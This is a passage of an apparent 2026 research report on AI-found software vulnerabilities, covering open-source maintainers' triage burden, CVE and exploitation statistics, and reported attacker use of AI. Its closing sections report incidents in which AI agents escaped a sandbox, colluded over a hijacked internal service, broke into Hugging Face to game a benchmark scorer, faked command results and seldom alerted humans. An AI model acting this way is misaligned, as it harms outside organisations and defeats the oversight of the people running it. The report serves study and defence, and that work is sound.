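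Six people assess cURL's security reports without pay (Stenberg, 2026, *The 2026 curl team*). They took a rest in the summer and delayed a release by two weeks to deal with whatever had piled up (Stenberg, 2026). In October, Stenberg wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and saw no end to the reports.

Since 26 October, cURL has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg writes in *Scrutinize our assessments* that anyone can then dispute the severity or propose a fix. Only reports of high or critical flaws stay private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below that level, so most of cURL's security work is now public. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws.

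Some reports describe serious flaws. In September, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects found that cURL could keep using memory it had already released, and that a malicious server could exploit this to run code on a machine uploading data to it. Stenberg calls it one of cURL's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, although an attack depends on so many conditions that a crash is the most likely result. Mythos Preview's single low-severity finding had suggested that there was little left to find in cURL, but this flaw weakens that impression.

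The November batch came from the same service. Besides the five vulnerabilities, it contained reports of 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that did not describe bugs, and one report whose suggested change would have created the vulnerability it described.

The share of real problems, 41 of 45 (91%), is almost the same as the 90.6% that security firms confirmed in Anthropic's open-source search. Only 11% were vulnerabilities by cURL's standard, which the project had recently tightened. The share counted as vulnerabilities therefore depends heavily on where an assessor draws the line between a bug and a vulnerability. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because the affected code is hard to reach.

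### Other maintainers

Nearly all the reports to wolfSSL proved valid, and many of the flaws were serious. Anthropic's dashboard lists CVE records for 12 separate wolfSSL flaws, six of them rated high or critical. Both wolfSSL and cURL are widely used C libraries, but a maintainer can't easily predict from one project's experience what a search of another will find.

Most open-source projects lack the staff that allowed Mozilla to fix 271 Firefox vulnerabilities for a single version. Anthropic says in its first Glasswing update that several maintainers told it they were severely short of capacity, and that some asked it to send reports more slowly.

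Linux kernel maintainers dealt with large numbers of automated reports before language models arrived. The fuzzing system syzbot reported 8,387 kernel bugs from 2019 to 2023, and developers fixed 26% of them within 90 days. Lbath and colleagues, citing coverage of the kernel maintainers' 2026 summit, report a hope that the surge will end once models have searched the existing code. Stenberg expected no decrease for at least several months.

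### How many reports lead to a fix

Lbath and colleagues compared programmes by how their reports reach the people who can fix the code:

| Programme | Route | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, before AI | Built into the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero, before AI | Selected reports to outside maintainers | 376 | 351 | 93% |
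| Big Sleep | The same | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | The same | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, before AI | Bulk reports to outside maintainers | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a security firm | The same | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, run by the security firm Trail of Bits | The same | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW | The same | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent without review | The same | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

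The pattern is clear, but the route may not be its cause. The OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures cover fixes made within 90 days, while the others count all fixes made by a certain date and cover reports that had only just arrived by then. XBOW's total includes reports that the companies rejected. The programmes also searched different software for flaws of different severity.

By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without review, and its model rated 175 of those flaws (16%) as high or critical in severity. Among the other 467 reports, the share was about 76%. Maintainers had fixed 14% of all the high or critical flaws by then, and only 2% of the rest. They seem to fix the dangerous flaws first, so the gap between the two groups' fix rates, 25% and 5%, may have little to do with the review itself. Age is a less likely explanation, because a larger share of the unreviewed reports dates from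 before the end of May.

Anthropic's dashboard also shows how its totals changed over five months:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Reports sent | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a fix doubled, but the number without one almost tripled because Anthropic sent more than six new reports for every fix. In May, Anthropic said fixes were few partly because the 90-day disclosure period had just begun. That no longer explains the lack of fixes for older reports. Even if all 629 fixes were for reports sent by 22 May, about 60% of those reports still had no known fix more than five months later.

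This estimate may be inaccurate because Anthropic may not notice fixes that maintainers don't announce, and because some of the early reports were probably duplicates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered its total in November after finding that many of its reports described the same bugs as its other reports.

### Where the time goes

Before a maintainer can fix a flaw, someone has to reproduce it. AI has made this step much easier. Stenberg says that building a working demonstration used to be a complicated part of a reporter's job and now takes "a prompt or two".

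Triage remains slow because AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive, and because models are bad at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability and how severe it is. Stenberg asks people who report bugs to write the first paragraph themselves, in a few sentences, partly because someone who can't do this hasn't understood the flaw.

Triage also delays reports before they reach maintainers. By November, the security firms that work with Anthropic had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the findings the firms reviewed. Some of the rest duplicated known bugs, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. Most of the 37,966 suspected flaws had not yet had an outside review.

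The maintainers then write a patch, add a test to keep the flaw from coming back, and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. cURL's maintainers also work out which versions have the flaw and publish an advisory. For software with several supported versions, someone may have to backport the fix, which means adapting it to older versions that people still use.

Finally, users don't get a fix until the next release. cURL's maintainers confirmed the serious flaw within hours of receiving the report on 15 September. They shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six but did not want to introduce new mistakes by rushing. If the previous version appeared on its planned date of 2 September, users got the fix about four weeks after the report.

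In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw at two weeks. That figure is probably too low because it excludes the slowest repairs, which were still unfinished.

### Why owners fix more of their own flaws

Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's own code, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies repair their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and have to go through coordinated disclosure. After searching their own software, Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft have also shipped many times more fixes than before, according to Lbath and colleagues.

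A company that searches its own code can also choose when to search, stop when its engineers have enough work, and send findings directly to someone who knows the code. But these companies published how many flaws they fixed but not how many remain unfixed, so the share they fixed is unknown. They also have more money and staff than most open-source projects.

cURL gives a hint that volunteers can do well too when they ask for the reports. Its maintainers had dealt with about 30 of the 41 real problems in Anthropic's November batch within two weeks. That is 73%, close to OSS-Fuzz's share, though cURL is an unusually active project. Stenberg says it may leave the scheme if the findings stay so trivial.

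### Patches written by AI

OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system that writes and tests fixes for the company's partners, has the best published result for AI-written patches. The partners later withdrew 0.53% of its fixes, according to OpenAI figures that Lbath and colleagues cite. People usually withdraw a fix because it has broken something. A fix that breaks nothing but leaves part of the flaw open may go unnoticed, so the failure rate could be higher than 0.53%. In one study of fixes from before AI, about 7% were incomplete in this way.

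Models' success rates are much lower when every attempt is counted. On a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed between 81% and 84%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%. The Defense Factory's rate covers only patches that passed its own checks, which presumably removed many failures. Such checks are also sometimes wrong. In another test, a model judging patches agreed with a careful human reader 85% of the time.

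Maintainers have accepted many patches written by AI. They merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, while 24% of its reports led to a fix. A ready-made patch may make a repair more likely by saving maintainers work, but Trail of Bits may also have written patches for the flaws that were easiest to fix. Maintainers merged every patch submitted from PortGPT, an agent that backports existing fixes to older versions of the Linux kernel. Its task is easier because someone has already worked out the repair.

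cURL's experience was less impressive. Some of the patches in the November batch were almost exactly right, but in most cases a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Stenberg still asks reporters to include a patch, because even an imperfect one helps explain the problem.

### When several people find the same flaw

When several people report the same flaw, as with the PHP flaw of October 2026, each may have a different deadline for publishing it. If one of them publishes early, the flaw becomes public even if the others are still waiting.

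Smaller collisions seem common. The security company VulnCheck found several flaws in Anthropic's public record that had apparently been patched before Anthropic reported them. In a similar case, AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. These collisions do little harm to users, but maintainers have to read each report to recognise it as a duplicate.

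Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they found with a language model as already public. This makes sense for bugs that others with similar models will soon find too. But the rule also covers flaws that took a restricted model thousands of attempts to find, and keeping those secret may still be very valuable. cURL's rule is based on severity instead, so the most dangerous flaws stay private however people find them.

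Publishing fixes for one batch of reports can also bring in the next, although this process makes the software safer. Stenberg describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who feed each new set of cURL fixes to their models and look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repair.

### Which defences have evidence behind them

Defenders can also make unfixed flaws less dangerous, or avoid creating flaws in the first place. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 such measures. A measure gets a strong grade if people have used it at scale, it improved security, and the evidence has been further confirmed and doesn't come only from a vendor. A moderate grade requires a measured effect on real software, supported by more than a vendor's word.

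| Measure | Grade | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | Memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 |
| Smaller attack surface | Moderate | Removing unneeded parts of the Linux kernel cut its attack surface by 50% to 85% |
| Automatic updates | Moderate | Half of the vulnerable machines had the patch after 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates |
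| Compartmentalization, which limits what one compromised part can reach | Moderate | After Chrome began separating websites from each other, reports of flaws that got past such barriers fell from nine to two in six months |

The evidence for memory-safe languages mostly concerns new code. Old C programs such as cURL would need a rewrite, and the benefit varies between projects. Stenberg counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in cURL so far in 2026 and estimates that a language like Rust would have prevented 14 of them, or 17%. Those 14 may matter more than their share of the total, since he thinks such a language could probably have prevented September's serious flaw too.

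AI may make rewrites cheaper. One group says it spent $8,600 to have agents convert cURL's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. During the roughly three weeks this took, cURL's developers made over 200 bug fixes that the copy lacks. Stenberg therefore doubts that such copies can keep up, and points out that a rewrite also introduces new bugs.

AI can also help with smaller changes. OpenSSH is a program for logging in to remote computers, and strangers can reach some of its code before they log in. Anthropic used a model to remove a fifth of that code. This eliminates any flaws in the deleted code without anyone having to find them, but users lose any features that depended on it.

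Automatic updates help, but 27 days is a long time when Mythos Preview can turn some patches into exploits within hours. Compartmentalization can limit the damage until the update arrives.

The evidence is weakest for some of the newer proposals. Two bug bounty programmes now require a proof with every report, but nobody has measured the effect. Nobody has measured whether identity checks on users of powerful models reduce misuse, either. Lbath and colleagues found no study that tested any of the 15 measures against an attacker using AI. The main recommendation for devices that no longer get updates is to isolate them from the rest of the network. This recommendation comes from government advice, and no measured results support it.

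## Public records of vulnerabilities and attacks

Many of the flaws reported to maintainers in 2026 ended up in the public CVE catalogue, so it roughly shows how many more flaws people are finding. CISA and several security companies keep similar records of attacks. In 2026 disclosures rose sharply and attackers exploited more vulnerabilities than in 2025, but neither repairs nor attacks clearly became faster.

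### The surge in disclosures

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The number of records grew for every class of vulnerability and for about two-thirds of the largest organisations that assign CVE numbers.

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers, found a smaller rise. Its monthly count of disclosed flaws doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The main difference is that GTIG's data end two months earlier. GTIG saw attackers exploit 141 flaws by the end of August, or one in 431 of those disclosed, which implies about 60,800 disclosures. Subtracting these and the survey's October count from the survey's total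 leaves about 12,000 for September. This is between the August and October figures, so the two sources' figures for the size of the surge seem consistent. GTIG's January count is 17% higher than the survey's, perhaps because the two date records differently or treat withdrawn ones differently.

The flaws were also rated as more severe. Among records with a severity score, the share rated high or critical (at least 7 out of 10) rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July–October 2026. A change in which organisations issue the records doesn't explain the increase. With the mix of issuers held constant, the share rose by 4 percentage points a year, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, then by 11 points to 57% in July–October 2026.

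Changes in scoring could explain part of it. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database began scoring only some records in 2026 because there were too many to score them all. Lbath and colleagues used the issuer's score where there was one, which limits the effect of that change.

Each month from July to October 2026, people also reported 6 to 11 times as many high- or critical-severity flaws that were at least ten years old as in a typical month of 2025. Most of this increase reflects the overall surge in reports, since the share of old flaws among records with a known age rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues could date only 2% to 3% of records outside the Linux kernel. In that limited sample, there is no sign yet that old flaws are running out.

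### How much of the surge comes from AI

Few records name an AI system as the finder. There were 268 such records in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, when they made up 2.4% to 2.8% of all records each quarter. Their number rose by about 2,000 while the total rose by about 50,000, so they directly account for only 4% of the increase.

The true share is almost certainly higher. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder. Even if all 2,290 were among the records that do, they would make up only 6% of that group. The CVE format also has no standard tag for AI, so a researcher who used a model may list only their own name. GTIG adds that cloud companies often fix flaws that AI found in their own services without requesting a CVE number, so those flaws never enter the catalogue.

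Other changes in the records fit the idea that AI made it easier to search for vulnerabilities. Vendors and software projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own products as a year earlier, whereas from 2019 to 2025 the number grew by a factor of at most 1.3 a year. Third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, issued 1.6 times as many. Vendors could always read their own code, so they probably got better at searching it or put more effort into the search.

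The number of different finders also rose, from 3,987 to 10,326. Records with a named finder only doubled, so the average finder had about a fifth fewer than before. The growth in these records therefore came from more people finding flaws, not from a few people each finding many more. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025, although their share had fallen every year since 2022. AI tools may have helped newcomers find flaws, but publicity about AI may also have drawn more people to the work.

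Some of the surge may come from giving CVE numbers to flaws that would previously have gone without one, rather than from new discoveries. Six issuers account for two-thirds of the surge: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. Garrity (2026) writes in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that his company, VulnCheck, deliberately issued more CVE numbers in the first half of the year. Similarly, the number of CVE-listed flaws under attack jumped starting in 2024, after three companies began numbering flaws in WordPress plugins on a large scale.

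One company's practices can't easily explain growth across every class of vulnerability and most large issuers. AI is probably an important cause of the surge, but the records are too incomplete to show whether it accounts for a tenth of the increase or most of it.

### Whether AI finds more dangerous flaws

GTIG compared flaws that AI had probably found with all others. Half of the AI finds allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the rest. GTIG rated 58% of the AI finds as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the other flaws. That leaves about 3% of each group with higher ratings.

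GTIG thinks this is largely because researchers often point their agents at infrastructure and at code that controls access. The survey supports that explanation. When Lbath and colleagues compared records from the same issuers, those that named an AI finder were rated high or critical about as often as those that didn't.

Attackers don't seem to favour vulnerabilities found with AI either. Garrity identified 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. The overall ratio of newly exploited vulnerabilities to new CVE records was 1.4%. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-assisted discoveries could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.2%, so these data rule out a large difference but not a modest one. A low rate may also mean that defenders fixed the vulnerabilities in time.

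### More vulnerabilities under attack

GTIG recorded 141 exploited flaws in eight months, more than the 127 it recorded in all of 2025. VulnCheck's totals are much larger. It counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*) and 495 in the first half of 2026. The table converts these totals to monthly rates. Its 2025 rate for zero-days is based on GTIG's count of 90, as reported in TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*.

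| Count | 2025, per month | 2026, per month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTIG, all exploited flaws | 10.6 | 17.6 (to August) | Up 67% |
| GTIG, exploited flaws it rates High Risk | 2.3 | 9.4 (to August) | Up fourfold |
| GTIG, exploited zero-days | 7.5 | 11 (to August) | Up 47% |
| VulnCheck, all exploited flaws | 73.7 | 82.5 (to June) | Up 12% |

All of the increase in GTIG's count of exploited flaws comes from those it rates High Risk. The others averaged 8.25 a month in both years. GTIG uses its own ratings, so this split can't be checked against other counts, but it suggests that the danger grew more than the total did.

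GTIG attributes most of the growth to n-days. If its totals include all its zero-days, attackers exploited about 3 n-days a month in 2025 and almost 7 in 2026, and n-days and zero-days each account for about half of the increase. However, much of the zero-day increase came in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 exploited zero-days that month, so the monthly average before August was only 9 or 10. August may be an outlier, especially since a single attack may use several zero-days.

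AI could explain the growth in n-days. GTIG suggests that models help attackers more with n-days than with zero-days because the relevant material is limited to code versions, release notes and published research, while a search for zero-days has to cover much more (NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*). GTIG describes AI's role only as a possibility, because an attack rarely reveals how the attacker wrote the exploit.

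VulnCheck's smaller increase may reflect what it counts. It combines reports from many sources, and a third of its exploited flaws are in systems for managing websites, mostly WordPress plugins. Its data also end in June, before the August jump. Another company, Rapid7, reported a rise of up to 40% in newly exploited flaws in a press release about the second quarter.

In all these counts, attackers use very few disclosed flaws. GTIG's share for 2026 was 0.23%. VulnCheck's ratio was 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, because disclosures grew faster than attacks. Both figures may still rise, since attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

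### Why sources disagree about speed

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that attackers are exploiting flaws much sooner than they used to. In 2018 and 2019, the first known attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after its patch, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues cite. The average fell to 5 days by 2023, and Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is −7 days, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch. VulnCheck, by contrast, found that the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell slightly in 2026.

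| Measure | Clock starts | Clock ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, mean | Patch | First observed attack | 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 in 2023, −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck, share | | Evidence of an attack by the day of CVE publication | 23.6% in 2024, 29% in 2025, 23.4% in early 2026 |
| VulnCheck, median | CVE publication | Evidence of an attack | 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
| Survey, median | CVE record | Entry in CISA's list | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |

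These results can all be true. A few early attacks can have a large effect on a mean. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after each is patched, and a tenth 115 days before its patch. The mean is −7 days, although nine of the ten attacks came after the patch. In VulnCheck's share, an attack one day before publication counts the same as one four months before. The share also wouldn't change if attacks after publication became faster, since an attack on the second day counts the same as one a year later.

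Most of the decline in Mandiant's figures also happened by 2023, before AI agents were finding flaws in real software, so AI discovery did not cause that part of it. AI may have contributed to the later fall.

VulnCheck's median fell by a third in 2026. But attackers exploited about 200 new flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025, so the change seems to come from flaws that attackers exploited later.

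The survey's median is stable, but it also has limitations. It includes only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record. If AI shortened an attacker's delay from six months to two, the flaw would newly enter the sample, and its relatively long delay would push the median up even though the attack came sooner. CISA's list is also small. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the year's newly exploited flaws against machines it had deliberately left vulnerable, and CISA had listed only 12 of those.

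In 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the CVE record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. Laboratory tests in which models turned patches into exploits within hours had suggested that exploits would appear sooner. However, attackers can keep their exploits private, and the many additional CVE records may include flaws that few people bother to exploit.

### How long repairs take

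The time vendors take to fix a flaw has hardly changed either. The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, gives vendors 120 days to fix the flaws it reports to them. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

This stability is weaker evidence than it looks. Many vendors may time their fixes to the deadline, which would keep the median just below 120 days until they were badly overloaded. The sample also leaves out flaws that vendors had not fixed, and none of its advisories credits an AI finder. The median reached 148 days in the latest quarter, the highest in the series, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

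The record in Chrome's public bug tracker is more encouraging. Chrome's developers took a median of 50 days to fix outsiders' reports from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI finder, they took 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have included better proofs or described bugs that were easier to fix. Chrome has far more engineers than a volunteer project, so its record is weak evidence about the open-source maintainers who had left most of their bulk reports unfixed.

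### Confirmed use of AI by attackers

In November 2025, Anthropic reported disrupting a cyber espionage campaign that it called "AI-orchestrated". This was five months before Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners, so attackers were using AI agents before the restricted models of 2026 were released.

The first known zero-day exploit that attackers probably developed with AI became public in May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to use it against many targets at once. The exploit was a short program that bypassed two-factor authentication, the check that follows a password, in a popular tool for managing computers. An attacker still needed a valid username and password. The flaw was a logic error in which a developer had written an exception that wrongly treated something as trusted.

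GTIG has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its evidence is the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because someone could have found it by hand and asked a model to write the code. Google told the vendor about the flaw, and this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with the exploit.

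Attackers gave AI a larger role later in the year. In early September, GTIG had "not yet observed" anyone using a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By mid-November, GTIG had found such a system in use.

The system, called exploit_agent, was on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. It compared popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw it fixed, then wrote an exploit and ran it without human help. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the server also held data stolen from victims, which suggests the system was used in real attacks, although the operator could have stolen the data in other ways. A note in the settings called the project a "pilot", so it may have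 been small.

Other attackers use open-source programs meant for authorised security testing. The FBI warned in November that attackers had been using one of these, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. According to the security company GreyNoise, cited in IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, attackers in another August campaign probably used language models against hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in the print-management software PaperCut became known.

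In the BeyondTrust case, by contrast, only defenders are known to have used AI. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let strangers run commands without logging in. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within seven. They stole data and installed malicious programs, including some that mine cryptocurrency. As Rescorla warned, disclosure gave attackers a flaw to use against anyone who had not yet installed the patch. If nobody had disclosed it, however, an attacker with a similar agent might have found it while no patch existed.

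AI also gives attackers exploits that don't work. After PHP's developers patched two flaws in October, hundreds of nonworking exploits appeared online. Defenders lost time checking them, but an attacker who relied on one would have failed.

### Two readings of the records

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why the pace of fixes and attacks has stayed roughly the same while disclosures have doubled. Defenders may be keeping up with a larger number of more severe flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, or may be using it in ways that the catalogues miss. The records don't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

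The stable repair times at large vendors favour the first explanation. But the CVE catalogue doesn't record whether users install the fixes, and attackers would still have had plenty of targets among users who were slow to update.

Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents, which supports the second explanation. Cost may be one reason. GTIG considers the price of powerful models and computing a main barrier for attackers. Some attackers now break into companies' cloud accounts to use AI at the victims' expense, in some cases running up charges of more than $100,000 in a day.

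Attackers may also be using AI without anyone noticing. GTIG says the current attack programs sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. An attacker who uses a model only to write an exploit and does the rest by hand may leave no sign of AI.

The timing of the data makes the comparison harder. The survey's data on attacks cover CVE records only up to mid-July, and VulnCheck's data end in June. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview at exploiting browser flaws, appeared in August, and the earliest reported attacks with ARTEX came the same month. Most of the data on attack times therefore come from before attackers could download such a model.

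## Cases in which models attacked systems without authorization

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. This fits the second of OpenAI's two pathways to harm, in which a model does damage without a malicious user. The exploit_agent case was different because its operator chose to attack other people's systems.

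### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular known flaw and retrieve a secret text. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate it from the internet and the other agents.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have not been solved by any model. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for a way to cheat instead. They discovered that they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

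Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with its safeguards on.

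The agents used a zero-day in the internal service to reach the internet. They then found Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of the company's infrastructure to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. In a separate episode on 19 July, agents took over one of OpenAI's machines with an n-day, a recently published Linux flaw. Faster patching would have helped only against the n-day.

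The agents did little damage to Hugging Face compared with the access they had gained. They downloaded four private code repositories, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with public models or datasets. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to the benchmarks, according to a later Hugging Face account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). One agent realised that it could delete or restart the company's servers and decided not to.

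### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. The company announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible.

To work out what had happened, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off the equivalent safeguards on the attacking agents. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

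OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in.

OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents in training began leaving each other notes in May, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents working on ExploitGym, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the internal service. It replaced the service, fixed the flaw they had used and resumed its cyber tests two days later, before the leaders responsible for handling incidents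 understood that the agents were communicating.

OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The full combination may have been rare, but agents had already been communicating and getting around network restrictions for two months. OpenAI could have acted on that behaviour before it reached another company.

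### What the agents wanted

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of them were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had already judged that their task had no solution, so they were looking for a way to trick the scorer.

The two accounts overlap. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. Scoring was the primary motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Another AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail.

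The agents had also misunderstood the scoring. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to generate the secret texts without exploiting anything. They didn't submit them because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any text obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face to get around this check, but OpenAI didn't use one, so they could have passed at once with the texts they had generated. What a model would gain from an attack is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will attempt one.

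OpenAI's training probably contributed. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the research model's training runs and found that this kind of cheating had increased as training went on.

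### Whether the agents knew they were out of bounds

The later investigation contradicts Fortune's July report (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was simply completing a task. Fortune cited Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may be right about that.

Wijk and colleagues checked transcripts for whether agents thought attacking Hugging Face was part of the test. None of the agents in those transcripts concluded that it was, and they often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

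Ethical doubts sometimes changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Only three to six agents in all the transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did.

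The investigation had several weaknesses. OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential information from the report, although it did not pay for the work. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators warn that it may have described other agents too favourably. Agents had also faked the results of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small, obvious tests of a method for fooling the scorer, but the investigators could not rule out subtler fakes.

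These weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain. They have less effect on the evidence that some agents knew they were acting without authorization, which comes from statements in those agents' own reasoning.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

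*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) compares these incidents with the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were doing capture-the-flag exercises in an environment run by another company. Their instructions described an offline simulation, but the environment was connected to the internet, so a model could have attacked a real organisation believing it was part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to break out of their sandbox to reach Hugging Face and recognised that it was outside their task.

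Misconfigured tests and models that deliberately go beyond their scope need different remedies. Siddik recommends checking every route from a test environment to the outside before a test begins. This would probably have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's case, but it might have missed the route OpenAI's agents took, because that route depended on a flaw nobody knew about. Preventing a similar attack also requires models that stay within their task when they find a way out, and monitoring that stops them if they don't.

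The distinction is not always clear. OpenAI's test was also badly set up, since it included impossible tasks and let supposedly isolated agents share a service. And a model given a false description of its environment may find signs that a target is real. If it continues anyway, the false description explains only why it began the attack.

### Two tests with opposite results

In OpenAI's later test on ExploitGym's hardest tasks, the surrounding systems that models could attack were decoys. The UK's AISI separately tested whether models would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for the attack, its targets were outside the task, and the whole environment was simulated. The two tests rank the models in opposite order:

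| | OpenAI's decoy test | AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | An attempt to access a decoy | A completed attack |
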